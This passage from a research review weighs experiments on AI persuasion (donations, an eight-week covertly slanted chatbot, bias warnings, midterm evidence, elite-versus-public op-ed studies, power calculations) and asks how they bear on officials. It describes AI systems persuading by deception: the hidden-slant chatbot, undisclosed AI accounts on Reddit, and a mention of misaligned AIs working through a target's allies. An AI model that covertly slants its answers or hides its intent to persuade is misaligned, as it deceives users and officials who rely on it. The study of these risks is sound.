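| halves the AI's effect | 13.0 to 6.5 | 6.0 to 1.1 | 7.0 to 5.4 |
| doesn't affect the AI at all | 13.0 to 13.0 | 6.0 to 7.6 | 7.0 to 5.4 |

A pattern like the top row's is perhaps the most plausible. If the AI's advantage over human persuaders comes from delivering more facts, it should have less effect on people who already know many of them, and its effect should fall by more than that of a human who offers fewer facts. But this reasoning relies on the proposed mechanism, and the published lead cannot confirm it.

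A pensions minister knows far more about the state pension age than someone at the 75th percentile of a survey panel. If the lead kept shrinking by 1.6 points for each step of the same size, it would take more than three further steps to disappear. The data do not show whether the decline continues at the same rate, speeds up or stops.

The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed its position, 48 percent ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. These shares are not measured against a control group, so the AI's 16.5 percentage point lead over the humans is more reliable than the shares themselves.

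### Giving away a pound

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers were a strong comparison group. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour. The researchers instructed the AI to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves.

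In the November 2026 revision of the paper, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. In an earlier version, the figures were 17.2 and 6.4. The AI's lead is clear in both versions. The claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because that ratio depends on the canvassers' effect, which is very uncertain. In the earlier version, the plausible range for that effect ran from zero to almost 13 pence.

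In that version, the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more on average. So more of the extra money came from larger gifts than from additional donors.

In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, by contrast, talking to a chatbot made no difference to donations. That may be because their chatbots gave advice about a decision, while this one had a single instruction to raise money. If so, an AI that merely advises an official may influence her actions much less than one set up to obtain a particular decision. The particular technique seems less important, since participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six it was not instructed to use.

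In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back. About five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effects of the human persuaders had also largely faded. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. Still, the drop is large and consistent with the fading seen after one month in the earlier British study.

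An action can have lasting effects even if the opinion behind it fades. The charity kept the money people gave in the spring, even though their generosity had worn off by September. Similarly, a minister who signs a ten-year contract the day after a persuasive briefing is still bound by it after she has forgotten the arguments.

### How close this comes to an official act

Signing a petition resembles some of the things officials do. Legislators add their names to colleagues' bills and to open letters, agree to meetings, and approve routine requests, often with little thought and few consequences for themselves. An AI that can raise petition signing among the public by twenty percentage points might have some effect on these acts too, if it can reach the official at all.

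The participants acted alone, within minutes, and in the same browser window as the conversation. Most consequential decisions take longer and involve more people. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug acts weeks after hearing the arguments, once colleagues, lawyers and opponents have had a chance to reply. She also has to answer for the result, as does a home secretary who restricts facial recognition and must defend the decision in Parliament and to the police. A Prolific user who signs a petition about the technology does not have to justify it to anyone.

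The donation resembles officials' decisions even less. Participants gave up part of a small bonus from the study. Officials mostly spend public money, and they risk criticism or losing their jobs if they decide badly. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the £1 gift as low-stakes and say that effects may differ for larger donations or votes.

In one respect, though, officials may act on their opinions more readily than the public does. Some of the gap between intention and behaviour probably comes from people who mean to do something and never get round to it. An official often has to decide, because a vote is scheduled or a file is on her desk. A modest change of opinion could then settle the matter if she has real discretion, as a judge or the head of an agency may, but even a large change might do nothing if a party whip or a superior controls the outcome. Counting petition signatures can't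 distinguish these situations. Whether a mayor adopts a policy is a much better test, and researchers have run that test in Brazil.

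## Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In the experiments described so far, participants discussed a subject because the study required it. Outside a study, people choose their own topics, and someone can use a chatbot every day for months without mentioning the minimum wage. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much AI persuasion changes people's views when the user has to raise the subject first.

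Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale who also worked on the tuition-fee experiments, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for a field experiment lasting eight weeks:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without letting on that it was doing so.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
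- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks with the slanted chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The larger effect is close to what the 2026 benchmark found for tuition fees, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

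The smaller effect could really be zero, or two or three times the estimate, but it is still well below that of the open conversation. If the groups were equal in size, an unadjusted comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 SD, and adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce that to ±0.05.

### Too little exposure, or too weak an argument

The average effect may have been small because the slanted chatbot rarely discussed the policy, or because its arguments were weak when it did. Both explanations are consistent with an average of 0.034 SD. If the policy came up for only one participant in ten, the chatbot moved each of those people by about 0.34 SD, nearly as far as an open conversation did. If it came up for half of them, the effect on each was about 0.07 SD, and if it came up for everyone, the slanted arguments had almost no effect.

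The timing also put the slanted chatbot at a disadvantage. The open conversation came at the end, whereas an argument from the first week had nearly two months to fade. In the British study, GPT-4o's effect shrank by more than half in one month.

A different experiment makes it unlikely that the arguments were worthless. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six ordinary chatbots that had not been told to persuade them. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, such as tax reform or ranked-choice voting, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes, and 44 percent of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views. Their measured opinions also shifted more than those of the travel group, though less than when researchers tell a chatbot to persuade.

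So a chatbot can change people's views without trying to persuade them, provided they spend ten minutes on the subject. But people rarely spend that long on a subject with a chatbot that has to hide its slant. Someone who asks what a tariff is wants two sentences, and a long case against tariffs would reveal the slant. The effect was probably smaller because the topic came up too rarely and the chatbot could say too little about it.

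It isn't clear how often ordinary users raise politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, cites estimates that 8 to 40 percent of US adults use AI for election information. A national election is a more common topic than any single economic policy.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion holds for the general public whether the problem was too little exposure or weak arguments, but for officials the difference matters. Weak arguments would probably fail with officials too, but their exposure could be much greater, because a topic that almost never comes up for most people may come up every morning for the official responsible for it.

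### What it costs to reach someone

Political scientists have long separated these two problems. In John Zaller's 1992 model, people have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are less likely to accept each one, because they know enough to notice when it conflicts with what they already believe.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion makes participants see the message, and so ignores whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. A voter who resents getting a message from a machine may never read it.

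Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of both steps by running simulations that combined the cost of getting voters to engage with the effects they had measured in surveys. In the published version, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI conversations and about $100 with standard campaign methods. If about 13 in 100 conversations change someone's mind, as theirs did on tuition fees, each conversation costs roughly $6 to $10. Most of this must be the cost of getting voters to engage, since a chatbot can produce a few hundred words for almost nothing.

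Even at a low cost per voter, a campaign can persuade only a limited number of voters this way. Chen and colleagues consider the standard methods much easier to scale up. At the response rate of their Meta advertisement, just under one percent, a campaign that reached five million voters would get about 44,000 conversations and persuade fewer than 6,000 people.

The estimates also predate the stronger chatbots tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. If a conversation now persuades 20 people in 100 instead of 13, and costs the same to arrange, the cost per persuaded voter falls to between $31 and $49. But a more persuasive chatbot has no effect on the 99 people in 100 who scroll past the advertisement.

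These prices would not stop someone who wants to influence one particular official. A company with a billion-dollar contract at stake could afford to spend $100,000 on persuading the person who awards it, but would have trouble getting access to that person.

### Warning people that the chatbot is biased

People who receive a message may still discount it because they distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

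Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger version added information about the possible political ties of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the lighter warning it fell by 0.93 points, and with the stronger one by 0.86. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28 percent, with a plausible range of 16 to 40 percent. It also reduced the share of people who abandoned their belief completely from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

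The real reduction may be larger than 28 percent. Every participant had a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how far agreement would have fallen without one. It would probably have fallen somewhat, because the researchers chose people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time. If so, the conversations caused only part of the fall, and the warning's effect of 0.34 points would be a larger share of that part.

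The people who saw the stronger warning wrote more than the others, and their writing was more argumentative. A politician might treat a briefing from a hostile think tank in a similar way. The warnings worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans, and on people who said they knew a lot or a little about the topic, so nothing suggests that expertise would make a warning unnecessary.

Officials may well be warier of AI than survey participants, even without a warning from researchers. They deal with lobbyists as part of their job, and some of them are the source of the warnings. Trump has often called AI "woke", and an official in his administration presumably starts out with some of the suspicion that DiGiuseppe and Robison had to create. Officials also have to think about how their use of AI looks. Participants who saw the stronger warning became 0.24 SD less supportive of politicians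 using AI to gather information on policy.

Even so, more than two thirds of the change remained after the strongest warning. If officials were as suspicious as these participants, a ten-point effect on the public would shrink to about seven points among officials, which is still large for a three-round conversation. Officials may also be less suspicious of a tool their department has approved, because approval suggests that the tool can be trusted.

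More general warnings also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave some participants a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds, and in one study told others about that chatbot's motives too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) showed people the chatbot's exact instructions on a card before the conversation. The card reduced persuasion, even though the researchers had chosen 60 British policy positions because AI had been especially persuasive on them in the earlier study.

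If disclosing the intent to persuade weakens persuasion, Kalla's slanted chatbot had an advantage over an openly persuasive one because it hid its intent. It still had so little effect, which is another reason to suspect that it seldom had the chance to argue at length.

### Why elections show no sign of AI persuasion

By the autumn of 2026, several writers were asking why such persuasive systems had made so little visible difference. Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion but is less sure of it, because persuasion is harder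 to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), written two weeks after the American midterm elections, makes the most detailed case. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending and did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

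This is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiments that worry people tested conversations with AI rather than advertisements. Elections also have many causes, so AI advertising could have gained the Republicans half a point in a year when other things lost them five, and the results wouldn't show it.

Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and 1.7 percent of them replied. Of those who did, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If the chatbot was as persuasive as those in the 2026 benchmark and changed the minds of 20 in every 100 people who replied, it would have persuaded about three of every thousand voters it contacted, too few for any poll to detect. The low reply rate is good evidence that exposure is a bottleneck, but it is almost no evidence of how the chatbot affected the people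 who stayed for an hour. Campaigns also weren't always trying to persuade voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that they used AI texting largely to hear from more voters.

Tadepalli also points to foreign propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, published in 2024, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many had the chatbot write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report came out before most of the models in the experiments existed, and OpenAI can only report the operations it catches.

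Covert influence is hard to observe, and a case on Reddit shows how long it can go unnoticed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The other users did not know they were debating a machine. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the experiment's extended abstract, circulated only after the accounts had been active for months. Nobody caught the accounts, and the public learned of them through later disclosure. The researchers discontinued the project, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has since examined the accounts' tactics.

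The Reddit case shows that AI persuasion can happen in public without anyone noticing, but not that it is common. The forum's users also ask for counterarguments, so getting them to read the AI's arguments was almost as easy as if they had been paid.

A different reply is that future systems, like the one in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, could also work through the target's allies and social media, so ignoring a text message would not protect the target from them. Tadepalli's argument does not cover this case, since he sets aside indirect methods such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

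On current evidence, the sceptics are probably right about the general public. Kalla's experiment supports them better than the midterms do, because it compared randomly chosen groups whose participants all used a chatbot. The sceptics' argument is much less reassuring about officials, because winning over one deputy minister could change a policy without showing up in any poll.

### The assistant on the official's desk

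Unsolicited messages may be even less likely to reach officials than voters. A voter who deletes a campaign's text has at least seen it. Staff often read an official's correspondence first, and they have good reason to be suspicious of a stranger with a strong opinion about a pending decision. If only one voter in sixty answers a campaign's chatbot, a minister is unlikely to spend ten minutes debating one that arrives by email.

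This limit doesn't apply to AI tools that officials use in their daily work. Someone drafting rules on rent control may ask an assistant about the subject twenty times a week, for summaries, figures from other cities and likely objections. A slant that an ordinary user would encounter once in two months would then appear in most of the official's working documents. The slant could matter even if it didn't change her mind, because she may pass a summary on to colleagues who never see the original.

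Any estimate of how much more such an official would move is a guess. If the slanted chatbot in Kalla's experiment had so little effect mainly because the topic rarely came up, an official who raises it constantly might move several times as far as the average participant, perhaps towards the 0.36 SD of the open conversation. But the twentieth slanted summary probably has less effect than the first. The longer a specialist uses the tool, the more chances she also has to catch an error, and one bad error could lead a whole department to stop trusting it.

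A developer could build the slant in, an intruder could add it, or a model could acquire it in training without anyone intending it. The CITP researchers found a mild slant in people's ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Just before the midterms, they had 160 users in five states ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, its answers leaned subtly towards the user's own side. An assistant like that would be more likely to harden an official's opinions than to reverse them, which is the opposite of what nearly all persuasion experiments measure.

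Officials may also start openly persuasive conversations themselves. A chatbot can't force anyone into one, as Kalla points out, but a careful official preparing for a hearing will often ask for the best case against her own bill. She would then closely read the other side's arguments, from a source and at a length she chose. Of the three conditions in Kalla's experiment, this situation most resembles the one that moved people by 21 percentage points.

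## The same op-eds read by the public and by policy professionals

An official who reads the other side's case closely may still be persuaded less than an ordinary reader. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports a direct test of this that predates persuasive chatbots. In this paired experiment, ordinary Americans and people who work in politics and policy read the same newspaper op-eds.

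The op-eds had appeared in national publications in 2014 and 2015, and all five took libertarian positions:

- **Amtrak** (*Newsweek*): after a fatal train crash, the writer argued that user fees should pay for transport instead of taxes, because politicians would rather open new lines than repair old ones.
- **Veterans** (*The New York Times*): Congress should replace the veterans' health system with private insurance and fund it in advance, so that the cost of caring for the wounded counts when it votes on a war.
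- **Wall Street** (*USA Today*): most bankers are not crooks, and finance gets money to companies that make useful things.
- **Flat tax** (*The Wall Street Journal*): Senator Rand Paul, then running for president, proposed a single rate of 14.5 percent.
- **Climate** (*The Wall Street Journal*): the case for alarm is falling apart, and politicians are bullying the scientists who question it.

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote all the op-eds except Paul's. Ekins and Kirby also worked at Cato. Cato paid the participants but let the researchers publish whatever they found.

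Each participant read either one op-ed, with its original masthead and byline, or no op-ed. Everyone then answered questions on all the op-ed topics. The Amtrak op-ed changed views about transport but barely changed views about banks or taxes, so its readers were responding to its argument and not just giving libertarian answers to please the researchers.

### Who counted as elite

The public sample was 3,571 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned $1 per survey. The sample size and the averages below come from *Errata*, a later list of ten corrections to the article.

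To recruit elites, the researchers emailed 32,498 people whom they considered political or policy professionals. They promised anonymity but offered no money, because many government officials are not allowed to accept gifts. After two reminders, 2,181 people took part, about one in fifteen of those contacted. Some of the others replied that they were too busy, and many journalists said their employers did not let them take surveys.

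Few of these people held formal power, according to the breakdown by occupation in the *Online Appendix* by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2016). Trade associations employed 563 of them, universities 429, finance 309, government affairs offices 305, think tanks 181 and the media 166. Only 79 worked for members of Congress, and another 34 were local planners. The mailing list included state legislators and their staff, but the breakdown has no category for them, and "other" covers just 73 people. Two in five participants worked for trade associations or in government affairs, where the job is usually to influence other people's decisions.

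About 72 percent of the elites had been to graduate school, compared with 13 percent of the online workers. The elites were also older, and more of them were white and male.

### About half the effect, on average

For each topic, the researchers combined four or five questions into one scale and scored both samples the same way. A standard deviation therefore represents the same difference in opinion in both groups, which avoids the problem with the invented transport officials, whose views varied little.

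The public moved by 0.52 SD on average and the elites by 0.28, or 54 percent as much. But the public's average includes a fifth op-ed, on climate, which the researchers left out of the elite version because they expected too few participants for six groups. That op-ed had the smallest effect on the public, so including it makes the elites look more persuadable by comparison. On the four op-eds that both groups read, the public moved by 0.58 SD and the elites moved 48 percent as much.

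| Op-ed | Public (SD) | Elites (SD) | Elite effect as share of public effect | Same share, main question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 | 82% | 86% |
| Amtrak | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60% | 100% |
| Veterans | 0.65 | 0.15 | 24% | 6% |
| Flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 | 21% | 48% |
| Average of these four | 0.58 | 0.28 | 48% | 57% |
| Climate | 0.28 | not shown | | |

If the four estimates are roughly independent, sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 36 to 61 percent for the average ratio. The ratio varies much more than that between op-eds. The op-ed on Wall Street moved elites nearly as far as the public, and the gap could be chance. The op-eds on veterans and the flat tax moved elites less than a quarter as far as the public. Someone who had tested only one op-ed could have concluded that elites are almost as persuadable as everyone else, or that they hardly move.

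One op-ed had no significant effect on elites, but which one depends on the measure. On the combined scale, it was Paul's flat tax op-ed. The researchers had also chosen one main question per topic in advance. On that question, Paul's op-ed clearly worked, moving elites by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while the veterans op-ed had no significant effect (0.05 points). Perhaps Paul persuaded some professionals that a flat tax was a good idea without changing their views on how much tax Americans should pay or who would benefit, which were the subjects of the other questions.

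On a 0–100 scale, the average shift on the main questions would be about 12 points for the public and 7 for the elites. The article also reports the increase in the share of people who agreed with the op-ed's author, using the middle of the public control group as the dividing line. That share rose by 20 percentage points among the public and 12 among elites. On the four op-eds that both groups read, the increases were about 23 and 12 points.

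Even the smaller effect is large for a few minutes' reading. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports an average effect of 0.21 SD across 20 survey experiments, including this one. These op-eds therefore moved the policy professionals more than such experiments typically move their participants, which suggests that the choice of message matters at least as much as the choice of audience.

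### What was left after ten days

The researchers surveyed the public again after 10 days, when 84 percent returned, and after 30 days, when 69 percent did. They followed the elites for only 10 days, and 1,358 of the 2,181 (62 percent) returned. Return rates did not differ clearly by which op-ed people had read.

In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) found that 52 percent of the op-eds' effect on the public remained after 10 days and 50 percent after 30, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten days. Coppock suggests that an op-ed brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind, which wears off quickly, and also supplies information, which stays. The 200-word AI messages in the British study also kept about half their effect for a month.

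Coppock and colleagues put the remaining effect at roughly half for the policy professionals too, but give no separate average. Half would be about 0.14 SD. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) gives more detail on the flat tax. Among professionals, less than half of the effect on the main question lasted ten days, while in the public sample Republicans kept 80 percent and Democrats 58 percent. The professionals' initial effects were 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, with standard errors of 0.25 and 0.20. The share remaining is therefore a ratio of two very uncertain numbers, and it doesn't show that professionals revert faster. Nobody measured the professionals' views after a month.

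People might have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. To check, the researchers gave a random half of those who returned after 10 days a new op-ed in favour of legalising marijuana, which might disguise the study's purpose. The new op-ed made a negligible difference to how much of the original effect lasted.

### Why the professionals moved less

The elites may have skimmed the op-eds, since they were unpaid and presumably busy. The original article reported that they spent 25 to 45 seconds less on each one than the online workers, who took two to four minutes. The corrected figures are less consistent, with elites spending 46 seconds less on the flat tax, 29 less on Wall Street and 26 less on Amtrak, but 31 seconds more on veterans. On average, they spent only 17 seconds less.

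The pattern is close to the opposite of what we would expect if skimming explained the weaker effect on elites. The veterans piece produced the largest gap between elites and the public in SDs, when skimming should have made it the smallest. The Wall Street piece is only about 350 words, so 29 seconds is a large part of its reading time, yet it worked almost as well on elites as on the public. Four op-eds are too few to rule out skimming, and time on a page is a crude measure of attention, since people with graduate degrees may read faster.

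Firmer prior views are a better candidate. Coppock's 2016 account treats persuasion as a weighted average of what a person already thinks and what the message tells them:

new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × position the message supports

The weight *w* is smaller when the old opinion is firmer. If a reader at 40 on a 100-point scale reads an article that supports a position of 80, she moves to 48 with a weight of 0.2 but only to 44 with a weight of 0.1. Her old opinion counts four times as much as the article in the first case and nine times as much in the second, so an opinion a little over twice as firm halves the effect.

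The professionals seem to have held firmer views. About 44 percent called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, compared with 25 percent of the public sample. Among people who read no op-ed, the two parties were about 2.5 points apart on the flat tax in the professional sample and just over one point apart in the public sample. The balance of parties can't explain the weaker effect among professionals, because their sample contained more Republicans, who were easier to persuade in the public sample.

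The flat tax results by party also fit this explanation. Professionals in both parties moved about half as far as their counterparts in the public, as they would if their views were about twice as firm. The parties were further apart among professionals, so professional Democrats probably began further from Paul's position than other Democrats, and professional Republicans began closer to it than other Republicans. If only that distance mattered, professional Democrats should have moved further than other Democrats. These estimates are imprecise, though, and strong party loyalty is only an indirect sign of how firmly someone holds a view on tax.

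The third possibility is that the professionals already knew the arguments. They are the kind of people who read the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal*, and the flat tax was an old proposal by 2015.

The control groups, who read no op-ed, offer a rough check on whether professionals had already absorbed these arguments. If they had, professionals in the control group should have been closer to the op-eds' positions than the public was. On transport they were further away, by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, and on the flat tax and veterans the two groups were within 0.2 points of each other. They were noticeably closer only on Wall Street, by 0.3 points, and there the op-ed still had most of its usual effect. That is some evidence against prior exposure as the explanation, because policy professionals surely knew that banks help companies raise money. But the check is clearly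 imperfect, because professionals have also heard replies to these arguments, which could cancel out the arguments' influence.

The reading times count against inattention as the main reason, but the results can't separate the effect of holding firm views from that of already knowing the arguments. The two overlap, since having heard the arguments on both sides is part of what makes an opinion firm. A better test would ask people beforehand how sure they were of their views and whether they knew the argument, or give some of them an argument nobody had published.

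The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot can search for arguments its user hasn't heard, or ask what she already knows and start from there. That would help it persuade a professional who has only read the standard case before, but would help much less with one who has weighed the question for twenty years and needs a lot of new evidence to change her mind.

### From op-eds to advice on a decision

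The ratio of about one half comes from a handful of one-sided articles by human writers, all from the same political perspective. Coppock and colleagues expect liberal or conservative op-eds to work similarly, but they did not test any. They also say their estimates may be an upper bound on the effect of op-eds in ordinary life, where people skip articles they expect to disagree with and newspapers often print the opposing view alongside.

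The bylines may have affected the two groups differently. Many people in Washington know what the Cato Institute stands for and can discount its arguments, whereas an online worker may never have heard of it. A chatbot's answer usually has no such byline. If recognising the source explains part of the gap, professionals might resist an AI model less than they resisted these op-eds. The experiment did not vary the byline, so it could not test this.

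The study also measured opinions rather than decisions. The elites answered anonymously, so they would never have to defend a new opinion on veterans' health care, and none of them had to cast a vote or draft a rule based on their answers. This was true even of the 79 congressional staff, who might have had some say in a real bill.

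## Paired experiments on political elites and citizens

The op-ed experiment is one of 26 studies that Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, combined in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). Each study paired an experiment on elites, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers, with one on ordinary citizens or another easily recruited group. Together the studies tested 162 treatments, meaning things the researchers varied at random, such as an argument, the wording of a question or a detail in a story about a foreign crisis.

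For each treatment, Kertzer compared the effect on elites with the effect on citizens. The two differed significantly in 39 cases, but in only 19 (11.7 percent) after he corrected for multiple tests. He concluded that elites and the public usually respond alike. If that holds for AI persuasion, results from survey panels carry over to officials with little adjustment, and the op-eds, which changed policy professionals' views about half as much as the public's, were an exception.

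### How the correction works

Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below 5 percent. Even if elites and citizens responded identically to every treatment, about 8 of 162 comparisons would pass this test by chance.

Kertzer used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to at most 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, equal to 0.05 × rank ÷ 162, where 162 is the number of tests. The limit is about 0.0003 for the smallest p-value, 0.003 for the tenth and 0.006 for the nineteenth. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. On average, at most about one of Kertzer's 19 significant results should be a false positive.

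The stricter test probably misses some real differences. Chance would explain about 8 of the 39 differences found before correction, so perhaps 30 were real, or nearly a fifth of the treatments. This estimate is rough because many of the comparisons come from the same people, but 19 is probably an undercount.

### Treatments that moved nobody

Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed the data in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 comparisons that seemed uninformative. Twelve of these came from the op-ed experiment and measured effects that nobody expected in either group, such as the Amtrak article's effect on views about banks. Within each study, they then averaged results that measured nearly the same thing, which left 90 more precise comparisons. The lower rows of the table are subsets of those 90.

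| Treatments included | Number | Significant elite–citizen gap | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full set | 162 | 24% | 12% |
| Without the uninformative ones | 139 | 26% | 12% |
| After averaging similar results | 90 | 36% | 23% |
| Elites took part in person | 52 | 27% | 19% |
| Significant effect on citizens | 28 | 46% | 43% |
| Significant effect on elites | 30 | 63% | 63% |

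Guntermann and Lenz conclude that Kertzer's finding holds, and most of these comparisons show no significant gap. The finding also holds in studies where researchers met the elites in person, so it isn't simply due to aides answering for politicians. But averaging similar results nearly doubled the share of significant gaps, as we would expect if noise had obscured real gaps.

The larger problem is that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on citizens and only 30 on elites. A treatment that affects neither group produces no gap between them, so it can't show whether they respond alike to treatments that work. Among the 28 treatments that moved citizens, 43 percent showed a significant gap between citizens and elites after correction.

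That figure is probably somewhat too high. Selecting treatments that had a significant effect on one group favours those where luck inflated that group's result, which also widens the gap between the groups. The problem is worse for the 30 treatments that moved elites, since elite samples are often small and only a large estimate reaches significance. But luck is unlikely to account for most of the 43 percent, because citizen samples are usually much larger and give more precise estimates. AI persuasion clearly moves the public, so 43 percent is a better guide than 12 percent to how often elites would respond differently.

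### Which group moved more

These gaps are absolute differences, so they don't show which group moved more. If a message moves citizens by 0.5 SD and elites by 0.2 SD, or the reverse, the gap is 0.3 SD. Averages of absolute gaps are also hard to interpret because sampling error alone creates gaps. In an experiment on 100 elites and 2,000 citizens who respond identically, it would produce an average gap of about 0.16 SD.

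Guntermann and Lenz plot the effects with their signs, and most are near zero. They don't count how often elites or citizens moved further, so which group moved further has to be judged from the individual studies, which disagree.

The op-eds moved the public more. *Biased by Design?*, a summary of research on how politicians and the public read policy information, also suggests that politicians are more resistant. Both groups misread evidence that challenged their beliefs, but politicians responded less to attempts to reduce this bias and were more likely to stick to their beliefs. By contrast, elites responded more than the public in the study of foreign approval that Dietrich and colleagues describe. In Rosenzweig (2021), one of the studies in Kertzer's set, citizens expected voters to punish a candidate who supported political violence, while politicians thought that supporting violence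 might even help the candidate.

In the two cases where elites shifted less than citizens, participants received information or arguments that many of them had reasons to resist, whereas foreign approval is only a cue. Elites may resist arguments more than citizens do but still be quite sensitive to signals that bear on their work, though a handful of studies is too few to establish this.

### What a non-significant difference can hide

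A non-significant difference may mean that two groups respond alike, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. A power calculation estimates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size.

With *n* people in the treatment group and *n* in the control group, the standard error of the effect, its typical error from sampling, is √(2/*n*) in SD units. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For a study to have an 80 percent chance of producing such an estimate, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives:

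people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in SDs)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD in one population therefore takes about 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600. Detecting a gap between two populations is harder because both effects are uncertain. Even with an unlimited supply of citizens, researchers would need about 800 officials, half of them in the control group, to detect a gap of 0.2 SD, and about 3,200 to detect a gap of 0.1 SD. The British House of Commons has only 650 members, and the Israeli Knesset has 120.

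Suppose a chatbot moves citizens by 0.36 SD, as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment did. The table shows how likely a study with 2,000 citizens would be to find a significant gap between citizens and officials if officials really moved half as far, or did not move at all.

| Officials taking part | Chance of detecting that officials move half as far | Chance of detecting that officials don't move |
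|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 42% |
| 400 | 38% | 91% |
| 800 | 58% | 99% |
| 1,600 | 77% | over 99% |

With 100 officials, the study would usually find no significant difference even if the officials were not persuaded at all. Samples of that size are normal in elite research, and in 21 of the 90 comparisons above, the elite sample had 50 people or fewer. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11 percent chance of detecting the effect it seeks. The op-ed experiment could detect a halving of the effect because it is much easier to find many policy professionals than many legislators.

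Researchers can manage with fewer officials by asking for opinions before as well as after the conversation, as the AI experiments do. This removes most of the noise that comes from people starting with different opinions. In Canada and Poland, a model based mainly on first answers explained about 79 percent of the variation in final ones. If that were true of officials too, researchers would need only about a fifth as many, perhaps 170 instead of 800 to detect a gap of 0.2 SD. A paired experiment on AI persuasion is therefore more feasible than it appears from the numbers above, though a gap of 0.1 SD would still be hard to detect.

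### Differences in who elites are

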